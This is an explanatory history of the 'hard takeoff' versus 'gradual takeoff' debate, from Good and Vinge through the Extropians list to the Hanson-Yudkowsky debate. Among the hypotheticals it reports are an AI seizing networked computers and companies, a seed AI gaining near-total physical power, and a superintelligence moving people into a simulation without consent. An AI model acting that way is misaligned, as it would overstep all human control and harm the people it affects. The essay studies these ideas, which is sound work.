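# Hard Takeoff and Gradual Takeoff: How the Idea Moved from Mailing Lists to Public Discussion by the Mid-2010s

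## What "hard takeoff" and "gradual takeoff" mean

A "takeoff" in artificial intelligence (AI) is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts hours or days (some writers allow months), too fast for people to respond while it happens. A gradual takeoff, often called a "soft takeoff", lasts years or decades. The terms came into use on email lists around the end of the 1990s, and by 2015 the idea had reached newspapers, popular books and the founders of a new AI company.

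A takeoff ends in superintelligence. The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, from the research group AI Impacts, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining this as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some writers use "the singularity" to mean the arrival of superintelligence, while others use it for any acceleration of technology that makes the future unpredictable.

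### Good's argument

The idea of a quick takeoff predates the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins his account with the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machines had started to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed a mechanism. In the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow.

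Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its standard form. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

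In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained how building one machine more intelligent than people could lead to a series of increasingly intelligent machines. Such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could make one better than the best machine people can make. Since people made the first machine, it could make one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine after that. This reasoning does not establish how large each gain would be or how long it would take. It depends on an assumption Chalmers later called the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

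That assumption can fail, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, or if the process still depends on something scarce, such as human labour or computing power.

### Recursive self-improvement and the ten doublings

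In this process, now usually called recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. Suppose developers have a system that does AI research about as well as they do, and they set it to work on a successor. It might find a cheaper way to train models, design a faster chip or adjust its own internal parameters. The successor is a better or faster researcher, so it makes a larger improvement in the same time, or the same improvement in less time. It then starts work on the next system.

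How long each round of improvement takes depends on what the system improves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Software also has delays, since training a leading model can take three months or more.

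A made-up example shows how much the pace matters. Suppose an AI's ability must double ten times (a 1,024-fold increase) to get from human level to superintelligence, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Each doubling takes | All ten take | The tenth alone takes |
|---|---|---|
| half as long as the last | just under 24 months | about 17 hours |
| as long as the last | 10 years | 12 months |
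| 1.5 times as long as the last | about 113 years | about 38 years |

Much of the dispute about takeoff speed is over which of these series is right. The starting pace also matters. If every doubling took a day, all ten would take ten days, which is a hard takeoff without any acceleration. The halving series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, lasts nearly two years when measured from human level, but someone who began paying attention after the fifth doubling would see the remaining five happen in about three weeks.

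The mathematics is short. Let *A* stand for ability, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on some power of it:

dA/dt = kA^r

Each time *A* doubles, its percentage growth rate is multiplied by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. An *r* of 2 gives the halving series, an *r* of 1 gives doublings of equal length, and an *r* of about 0.4 gives doublings that lengthen by half each time. For any *r* above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, because some limit would intervene first. He also shows that growth becomes infinite only if the time for one turn of the loop shrinks towards zero. If each turn has some minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite.

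The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early argument for the halving series in 1985, when computing speed was doubling at regular intervals. If AIs designed the chips, each doubling would make the designers work twice as fast and halve the wait for the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the whole infinite series would take four. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse. Ord objects on practical grounds that chip progress has needed ever more researchers and capital, and that there is a limit to how quickly anyone can bring a new generation of chips into production.

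In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated takeoff as a question of returns on investment, asking how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking. He gave three possible answers and a reason for each.

- In a "fizzle", each further gain costs exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement soon runs out.
- In a "combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, which has long reinvested its discoveries and grown at a roughly steady percentage rate.
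- In an "explosion", AI outpaces all earlier growth because it can do something its makers never could. People who invented agriculture or science could not use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the explosion but presented the question as an open problem. The evidence is still thin. Chan and colleagues, using historical data from three areas of AI research, estimate that after full automation each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. In the example above, all ten doublings would then take just under four years. The estimate assumes that computing power and data do not hold research back, and for two of the three areas the range of uncertainty includes values at which doublings would get longer. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself. For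 that, a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive; they put the recent figure at around 9%, and rising.

All of this treats ability as a single number, which is a weakness. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out an odd implication of such models, which is that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. There is also no agreed definition of "1,024 times human ability", so the example is useful for little beyond showing how series add up.

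### Four questions inside the word "hard"

People who call a takeoff "hard" are often making several claims at once. It helps to ask four questions separately:

1. How long does the takeoff last?
2. Does ability jump suddenly, or does it climb without a break?
3. Is the takeoff local, meaning that one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world?
4. Does self-improvement cause it?

The definitions at the start of this section cover only how long a takeoff lasts, as do the time ranges in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

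People easily confuse duration with suddenness. A teaching text from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes that fast progress can follow a predictable curve and that a long takeoff can include surprising breakthroughs. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. As Fermi drew out a rod that absorbed neutrons, the reaction became self-sustaining and its intensity doubled every two minutes, until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had alone multiplied at the same rate, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken less than a second and a half. The curve is smooth in both cases. Yudkowsky says the example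 is not evidence about AI, only a simple process to think with.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That counts as a gradual takeoff on the definitions used here, though few people outside the subject would call it slow. Later writers have made the label "slow takeoff" even more confusing by redefining it.

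Whether a takeoff is local is a separate question from how fast it is. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted that once machines can do human work, the world economy will double in somewhere between a month and a year, but he does not expect any single AI to dominate it. A faster takeoff does make a large lead more likely. If ability doubles every 12 months, a project three months behind the leader has about 84% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every week, that project has less than 1/8,000 of the leader's ability. The informal word "foom", from a 2008 debate, refers to a takeoff that is both hard and local.

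A hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, as the introductory website AISafety.info points out. Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce large enough leaps before self-improvement got under way. Self-improvement could also happen without a hard takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a continuous build-up to it. So an argument against self-improvement does not rule out every kind of hard takeoff, and evidence that AI has begun to help design AI is not enough to show that a hard takeoff will happen.

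### Takeoff speed and arrival date

How fast a takeoff runs is also a separate question from when it starts. The AI Impacts glossary has separate entries for an "AI timeline", which is an expectation about when events such as human-level AI will happen, and "takeoff", which is the emergence of superintelligence and is usually described by its speed. Chalmers combined a cautious view of the date with openness to a fast takeoff. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. For the later step, from a machine somewhat beyond the best human mind to superintelligence, he thought "within years" a reasonable suggestion and used "within decades" to be safe. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his error about the date is not evidence about how quickly such a machine could improve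 itself.

Readers confused the two questions partly because the same people held views on both. According to the essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Christiano popularised the term "slow takeoff" while also expecting a later arrival than many others, and readers treated the two opinions as one. The essay also gives a reason to expect a smooth takeoff to go with an earlier arrival. In a smooth takeoff, AI starts contributing to AI research early, so the whole process may take less calendar time than one in which little happens until a sudden jump at the end.

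### Why speed matters for safety

People worry about speed mainly because it could leave too little time to correct mistakes. With ordinary technology, people release something imperfect, notice the harm and repair it. CeSIA gives the example of "jailbreaks", tricks that get an AI system to ignore its restrictions. Developers can fix these weaknesses as users find them if takeoff is gradual, but in a fast takeoff they may have to find them all before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix is ready. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

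Chan and colleagues allow that AI might speed up safety research as well, but they doubt that protective measures would keep pace everywhere. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, transport and administer each dose of vaccine. A hard takeoff is not bad by definition, and Yudkowsky, who did the most to argue that one was likely, thought the outcome would depend on the AI's goals. But people would have to get those goals right before the takeoff began.

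## The Extropians list and the Singularity Institute, 1998–2005

The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" are older than the blogs and books that made them familiar. The earliest known examples are from September 1998, when Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used both in a discussion organised around the Extropians email list. The Extropians were a loose movement of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Vinge and others had already written about a change lasting days or hours, but they had no agreed name for it.

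### Claims about speed before 1998

Vinge set out his view in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the American counterculture, printed a version that winter. In *The Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

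Vinge quoted Good on the intelligence explosion but had his own reason for expecting rapid change. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because their adaptations have to be tested in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a break with the human past as wide as the gap between people and the lower animals.

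Vinge never settled on a figure for how fast the change would happen. He wrote that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", and that the event that set off the change might surprise even the researchers responsible. When he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, he could only compare it to the rise of humankind. For a picture of major changes within hours, he referred readers to the novelist Greg Bear. This amounts to a hard takeoff, but Vinge supported it with analogies and did no calculation. AI was also only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. The others were computer networks that "wake up", people closely linked to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

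Three years later, Dan Clemmensen's *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) was more specific. It described an entity slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person, running on computers across the internet. The entity would rewrite its own software until it made the best possible use of every machine it could reach, which Clemmensen thought would take "a few hours at most". It would then buy into suitable companies and order new machine tools to gain control of physical things. He estimated that a human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for that step, and that the entity might manage it in hours. Clemmensen did not call this a takeoff, and he expected the first such entity to be a partnership between a computer and one or more people.

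By 2002, Clemmensen had lost his copy of the paper. The Australian writer Damien Broderick still had one and reposted it to SL4, a list Yudkowsky had started for people already comfortable with the most startling ideas about future technology. Much of the early discussion survives only in mailing-list archives, so an older use of "hard takeoff" could easily turn up.

### Vinge's three futures

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity tended to wander. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, including Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. Among those who did not were I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian. Vinge replied to the comments,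 and anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

The earliest known uses of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" are in those replies, which were available by 7 September. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had criticised the assumption that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of the first superhuman intelligence. Vinge answered that he did expect a "superfast" transition, but that he hoped for a slow one, or "soft takeoff", because it would be much safer. Replying to someone else, he imagined a hard takeoff during an arms race in which two states each believed that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good, and took greater and greater risks in the final hours. Vinge did not explain either term, so he may have assumed his readers already knew them.

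On 16 September, Hanson forwarded a message to the list under the heading *Singularity: Vinge responds*. In it, Vinge (1998) divided the future into three possibilities: no singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; "a hard takeoff"; and "a soft takeoff". He gave no durations and said that each kind of takeoff could come about in many ways. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff through AI. "Intelligence amplification", meaning technology that makes people themselves more intelligent, might develop slowly and then become explosive. After remarking that it was foolish to bet, he ranked the outcomes from most to least likely:

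1. a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution";
2. no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its machines as a single organism.

"Fine-grained distribution" means intelligence spread across very large numbers of small, connected computers. In a short 1996 piece attached to his earlier replies, Vinge pictured a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities shifted as the connections between them changed. In the future he thought most likely, change was therefore extremely fast, but no single AI pulled ahead of the rest of the world.

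His first choice was a very hard takeoff, and his second, nearly the opposite, was no singularity. In his replies, he had suggested that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware, though he said he was not claiming this was true. If so, every tenfold improvement in computers would add the same fixed amount to what programs could do, and decades of faster chips would bring little. His ranking shows that he was not confident about how fast AI would improve.

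### Hanson's complaint

Hanson replied to Vinge's message the same day, in a post included in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He had hoped for a specific, testable claim and was disappointed to conclude that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than big changes after the arrival of superhumans. Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would be, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

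This was a little unfair to Vinge, who had given a reason in his reply to Bostrom. He said, as he had in 1993, that faster machines would run faster simulations. But Hanson had raised two objections to that argument on 7 September, and Vinge addressed neither in his selected messages. First, progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, even though human brains ran no faster. Second, computers had become vastly faster over the previous century, but progress had not sped up much in response.

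The programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers might still be too weak to matter, and that their effect would appear once they supplied most of the world's thinking power. Hanson replied that if total computing power was what mattered, and it kept growing at its current rate, the doubling time would be about two years. He was not sure that was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

Hanson thought the closest thing to a coherent argument came from Yudkowsky, who had described chip researchers that were themselves computers. This idea gives the same halving series as Solomonoff's 1985 argument. Hanson asked what the speed of improvement was supposed to depend on. If it depended on all the thinking in the world, hardware should have improved much faster as the human population tripled after 1930, but the doubling times had not followed that growth. If it depended on the number of hardware designers,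 doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, which he doubted anyone expected.

Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. He wrote that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback and that it did "not describe a plausible situation". His real grounds were nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), quantum computing, and increases in intelligence as well as speed. With as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years. The singularity would then follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". By his own account, the estimate rested on an amateur's knowledge of fast hardware.

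In August 2001, Charles Hixson reread Yudkowsky's essay and, despite the earlier disclaimer, calculated that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) explained again that the illustrative series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and could begin only once AIs could do research as well as people.

Others on the 1998 list doubted the feedback argument. Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected this loop to continue but saw no reason why it should go from exponential to explosive. In the last of the selected posts, Mitchell Porter joked that he had found out what would happen at the singularity: he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin.

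### One self-improving AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit corporation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began work in July 2000. Yudkowsky had described the project earlier that year in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), where he wrote that he intended to spend his life making it real. The institute wanted to build a self-improving AI and make it safe, so it was trying to bring about the event that its own publications described as dangerous.

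The Singularity Institute's main early publication was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design for an AI that would reliably benefit people. Its glossary defines a hard takeoff as a scenario in which "a mind" passes from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence" to far beyond it "over the course of days or hours". Unlike Vinge in 1998, Yudkowsky gave a duration, and he also specified that a mind takes off. Under his definition, a takeoff may start below human level, which makes it slightly longer than one that starts at human level.

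Yudkowsky was less exact elsewhere in the same document. In a table comparing what a cautious forecaster would assume with what a cautious engineer should assume, he put a hard takeoff at "weeks or hours" and a slow one at "months or years". He explained the difference between forecaster and engineer with the example of a toll bridge. Someone predicting revenue should expect half the planned traffic, while someone designing the bridge should expect ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks.

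| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | months or years | weeks or hours |
| Self-improvement | slow, needs human help | rapid, directed by the AI |
| Power | AI depends on the human economy | AI has its own nanotechnology |
| Mistakes | people can switch off the first version | the first version must have no fatal errors |

The engineering advice in the right-hand column does not depend on a hard takeoff being likely. A safety method that works in the worst case should also work in an easier one, and Yudkowsky noted that a small chance of a disaster affecting billions of people can deserve as much preparation as a near-certain problem affecting millions. But he also wrote that he thought an "ultrarapid takeoff" was the most likely scenario. In his default scenario, a single "seed AI", designed to improve itself, would reach superintelligence and gain almost complete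 physical power over the world.

Yudkowsky's default scenario was much narrower than Vinge's. Vinge's very hard takeoff spread across a network, and his list of causes included biology and enhanced people. Yudkowsky's takeoff was fast, local and driven by self-improvement, and people began to use "hard takeoff" to mean all three together. In a September 2004 comment on the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), institute co-founder Brian Atkins used the term for a singularity driven by a rapidly self-improving process. He imagined people looking back on a period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when everything changed.

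### What list members disputed

By the end of 2001, the hard takeoff was the standard model on the Extropians list, though not all members accepted it. Yudkowsky's remark about people "in denial" of it bothered Spike Jones, another member. In a post of 27 December, *how shall the singularity take off?*, Jones (2001) agreed that it was perhaps the best-known model but asked for alternatives, with equations if possible. He suspected that a growth equation might contain a term nobody had noticed because it had always been zero at historical rates of growth. His example was a second AI that tried to stop or reverse the progress of the first, much as some people oppose new technology. The result might be a soft takeoff, or several failed attempts before one succeeded.

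The replies soon turned from equations to ownership. Molloy (2001), in *Who Owns The Singularity?*, argued that very rich people in the technology industry would have the first chance to decide how the transition went. In the same thread, the novelist Charlie Stross (2001) suggested that members think about limited companies, which already own property and give one another instructions. Both were asking about institutions, which a picture of one AI improving its own code leaves out.

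Some members objected to the definition. In July 2001, Westrup (2001) accepted that a mind able to improve its own intelligence could bootstrap itself to enormous power, but pointed out that this implied no particular "cycle time", so each round of improvement might take an hour or a decade. In May 2002, Robert Bradbury questioned whether a hard takeoff was possible, at least in the physical world, because he thought humanity might need about a thousand years to adapt. Leitl (2002) accepted that physical things can only grow so fast, but answered that exponential growth soon reaches an enormous scale, and that machines built from easily available material would not need many years to dim the Sun. He thereby conceded that rebuilding the physical world might take years rather than hours or days, even if a mind could improve itself in an afternoon.

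In April 2002, Jones described the hardest takeoff he knew of, which he believed Yudkowsky and others favoured. In the last few minutes before the singularity, the AI writes all the software it needs and then moves everyone into a simulation without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, answered that any superintelligence could do this, but that doing it without people's consent would violate the principles of Friendly AI. Jones also wondered whether simulated people would become suspicious when AI failed to arrive, and Yudkowsky joked about the fifty years for which AI had supposedly stagnated. Yudkowsky did not comment on the timescale, and nobody in the exchange gave a reason for expecting minutes instead of months.

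### What the public would make of it

These arguments reached few people, but the word "singularity" was already in wider use. In December 1999, the columnist Michael Swaine used it in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, to mean rapid technological change and the resulting failure of prediction. Yudkowsky objected that this was not its historical meaning in a letter that the magazine published in March 2000. More than a year later, he was still correcting people and reposted the letter to the list (Yudkowsky, 2001).

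Yudkowsky expected much worse misunderstandings of AI itself. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he reasoned that public approval would speed up AI research and help non-profit projects raise money. Public disapproval would slow AI research and give it a bad name, including work on safe AI, but would barely slow the growth of computing power. He thought this a bad combination because more powerful computers would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely, and would allow a faster takeoff. He wrote that the most likely cause of disapproval was a "technophobic panic", and he thought public misinformation had "a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time".

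He was equally pessimistic about regulation. Every compulsory safety feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be unbreakable or impossible to remove, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought such rules appealed to people because they sounded absolute, and that they rested on a false picture of AI as a resentful slave in need of restraint. If anyone campaigned for Congress to regulate AI, he expected the final rules to be "completely unworkable". Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce, just as a law requiring well-organised code could only make programmers write code that looked well organised. He preferred informal pressure among researchers and support for the projects that took safety seriously.

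The point about enforcement is serious, but the rest of the case is weaker. Yudkowsky relied on the proposals he happened to have heard, and on the hope that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make AI safe. Elsewhere in the same document, he predicted that growing computing power would eventually make building an AI much easier than making one safe. After that point, being first would be little evidence that a project could handle the danger, and his reason for leaving the matter to the leading projects would be much weaker. He conceded that his own work might clear up the public's misconceptions, but said he would be very surprised if it did.

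### Vinge's contrast in 2005

Vinge returned to the subject in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, where he now gave both terms a duration (Vinge, 2005). A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. The lack of warning was as important to him as the speed, and he compared the start of a hard takeoff to that of an avalanche or an earthquake. He had not adopted the narrower meaning. The one work he cited for a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a 1983 story in which the new intelligence arises in engineered human cells.

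He still considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, but called it a "Very Bad Thing" and found it hard to be optimistic about one. He thought it might come from an innocent experiment, a marketing success or the chaotic end of an arms race. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff, and he repeated the contrast in a 2008 magazine essay.

Vinge doubted that banning research would work, as he had in 1993. He recommended intelligence amplification because it might let researchers keep up with events, though he admitted it might not slow the transition. His friend Mike Gannis had objected that people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, and that machines designed from scratch could be less destructive. Vinge accepted that the danger was real. He proposed encouraging public research, so that secret military projects would not be the only ones, and letting as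 many people as possible benefit from it. Yudkowsky had expected the public to get in the way, but Vinge described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom" and hoped that large numbers of thoughtful people, connected by the internet, could follow events and give good advice.

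## The debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008–2013

In 1998, Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his claims about how fast things would change after the first superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky answered Hanson at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. They argued for several weeks about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller.

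In Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. For Yudkowsky, a fast rise meant weeks or hours, not years or decades.

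### Hanson's growth arithmetic

Hanson expected fast change too. He saw history as long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate, and counted the arrival of humans, farming and industry among the jumps. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If the next jump shortened the doubling time by the same factor as one of the last two did, the economy would double in somewhere between about three weeks and three months.

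| Period | Economy doubles in | Change from the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 278 times faster |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times faster |
| Next, after a 60-fold jump | about three months | 60 times faster |
| Next, after a 278-fold jump | about three weeks | 278 times faster |

Even at the slower of the two new rates, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year, growth that currently takes 60 years. In 2008 Hanson himself gave an even faster range, with the economy doubling every week to every month after a transition of a few years at most. He belongs on the gradual side because he expected the transition to take years and the growth to be spread across the economy, with no single AI far ahead of everyone else.

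Two jumps are not much to base a forecast on, and Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky thought Hanson should not extrapolate at all past a change in what causes growth. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of what computer chips can do, depended on human engineers whose brains had always run at the same speed. Yudkowsky could not say what the doubling time would be if much faster minds replaced them, but he was confident that progress would speed up. He also thought it made no sense to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next big innovation was a self-improving superintelligence or a series of pills that each added five IQ points.

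Hanson replied that he had made no such claim. He said his estimate was an average over his uncertainty about what would come next, and different innovations might have different effects. This resolves the apparent inconsistency but also weakens his case against a hard takeoff, because an average over all possible innovations gives little reason to think that a self-improving AI, if that is what comes next, will produce average growth.

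### The UberTool test

Hanson opened the autumn debate on 12 November with an invented company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. UberTool has found tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the best improvements to itself, use them to make its toolmakers more productive, and enter other markets only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

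Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and his team spent years building them. In 1968, they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood how powerful computers could be earlier than almost anyone, and he was using them to build better computer tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without taking over any large part of the economy.

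Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed a few key ideas, or that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. He added that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If nobody would believe UberTool's business plan, he asked, why believe that a small group of AIs, or a single one, could do the same?

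Yudkowsky answered in *Recursion, Magic*, a post of 25 November. He wrote that a computer might make people 10% better at various tasks, including some involving computers, but "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice". People still did most of the work of improving computers. He thought things would have been different if Engelbart had gained one IQ point with each click of his mouse.

Hanson found the 10% figure hard to believe, even for the task of making better computer tools. Yudkowsky conceded that computers made people far more productive at some jobs, such as difficult calculations, but said that only gains people could reinvest in making still better tools mattered here. The distinction is good, but the 10% was a guess, and his reply does not address Hanson's point about small insights. A cleverer Engelbart would still have needed thousands of them, so Yudkowsky had to show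 that one mind could find them without the community.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's case rested on a concept he called optimisation, meaning the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Putting a car's parts together at random would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, so any process that can produce one must be a powerful optimiser. He measured optimisation in bits. A result with 40 bits of optimisation is one that random sampling would produce about once in a trillion attempts. Natural selection and human thought both optimise, but human thought does it much faster.

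Yudkowsky separated what a process produces, which he called the "object level", from the structure of the process itself, the "meta level". Natural selection produced dinosaurs and cats while its own method of mutation, reproduction and selection stayed much the same. People produced science and technology with brains of the same basic design as those of the first farmers. Discoveries make other discoveries easier, so the products improve at an accelerating rate, but the process that produces them hardly changes. In the rare cases when it changes, as with the arrival of sexual reproduction or science, a faster period begins. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no fixed part doing the optimising.

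In a later post, he divided the speed of optimisation at any moment into three parts:

- how many better designs lie close to the current one
- the resources available for the search, such as computing power or the size of a population
- how much searching those resources buy, which depends on the design of the searcher

Farming greatly increased the second by multiplying the number of people. A self-improving AI would also increase the third, and could keep doing so.

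Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process matter most, the biggest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He looked at five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. At most two of them were changes of the kind Yudkowsky had singled out. Among more recent events, the rise of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, although Yudkowsky's theory implied that the rise of humans should have had by far the largest effect. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much.

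Yudkowsky said it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions, and he questioned whether growth was the right thing to measure. If a new type of wolf uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting, it will replace the old type, but the wolf population may well fall if there are only so many rabbits. A count of wolves would then show a decline even though evolution had produced a better hunter. He would have preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones.

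The wolf example shows that numbers can mislead, but Yudkowsky still had not compared his theory with any measurements. Hanson wrote that if Yudkowsky could not check his ideas against history, he needed other data to justify much confidence in them. Yudkowsky answered that how much data he needed depended on how much weight he put on the ideas. He said he needed a close fit to the data to predict a doubling time, but much less to judge whether the possible curves fell into the "narrow range" that would allow a gradual takeoff. But to know that the range is narrow, he needed some idea of which curves were likely.

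Beyond the fossil record, Hanson argued that every comparison leaves out some details, so it should be judged by whether it keeps the ones that matter for its purpose. For example, someone packing a toolbox cares about a hammer's weight, while someone in a thunderstorm cares that it is long and conducts electricity. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth on many different cases, while Yudkowsky had developed his own ideas, which few others had yet used.

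Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's grouping also needed a defence. He said that to use one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He wanted to reason from causes, as a chemist who knows how hemlock's molecules act on the nerves might predict that it would kill Socrates without having seen anyone drink it. Chemists had tested their knowledge of molecules on many other substances, but Yudkowsky had no comparable results about self-improving minds. Hanson was therefore right to ask for more evidence before giving Yudkowsky's theory much weight.

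### Cascades, cycles and insight

Yudkowsky then tried to explain why progress might jump even if no one worked harder. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November, begins with cascades, in which one development leads to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Food surpluses also supported cities, where people could specialise. He guessed that something similar had happened in human evolution, where better models of other minds led to language and politics, which then rewarded intelligence. Chimpanzees never took the first step, although only a few million years separate them from people.

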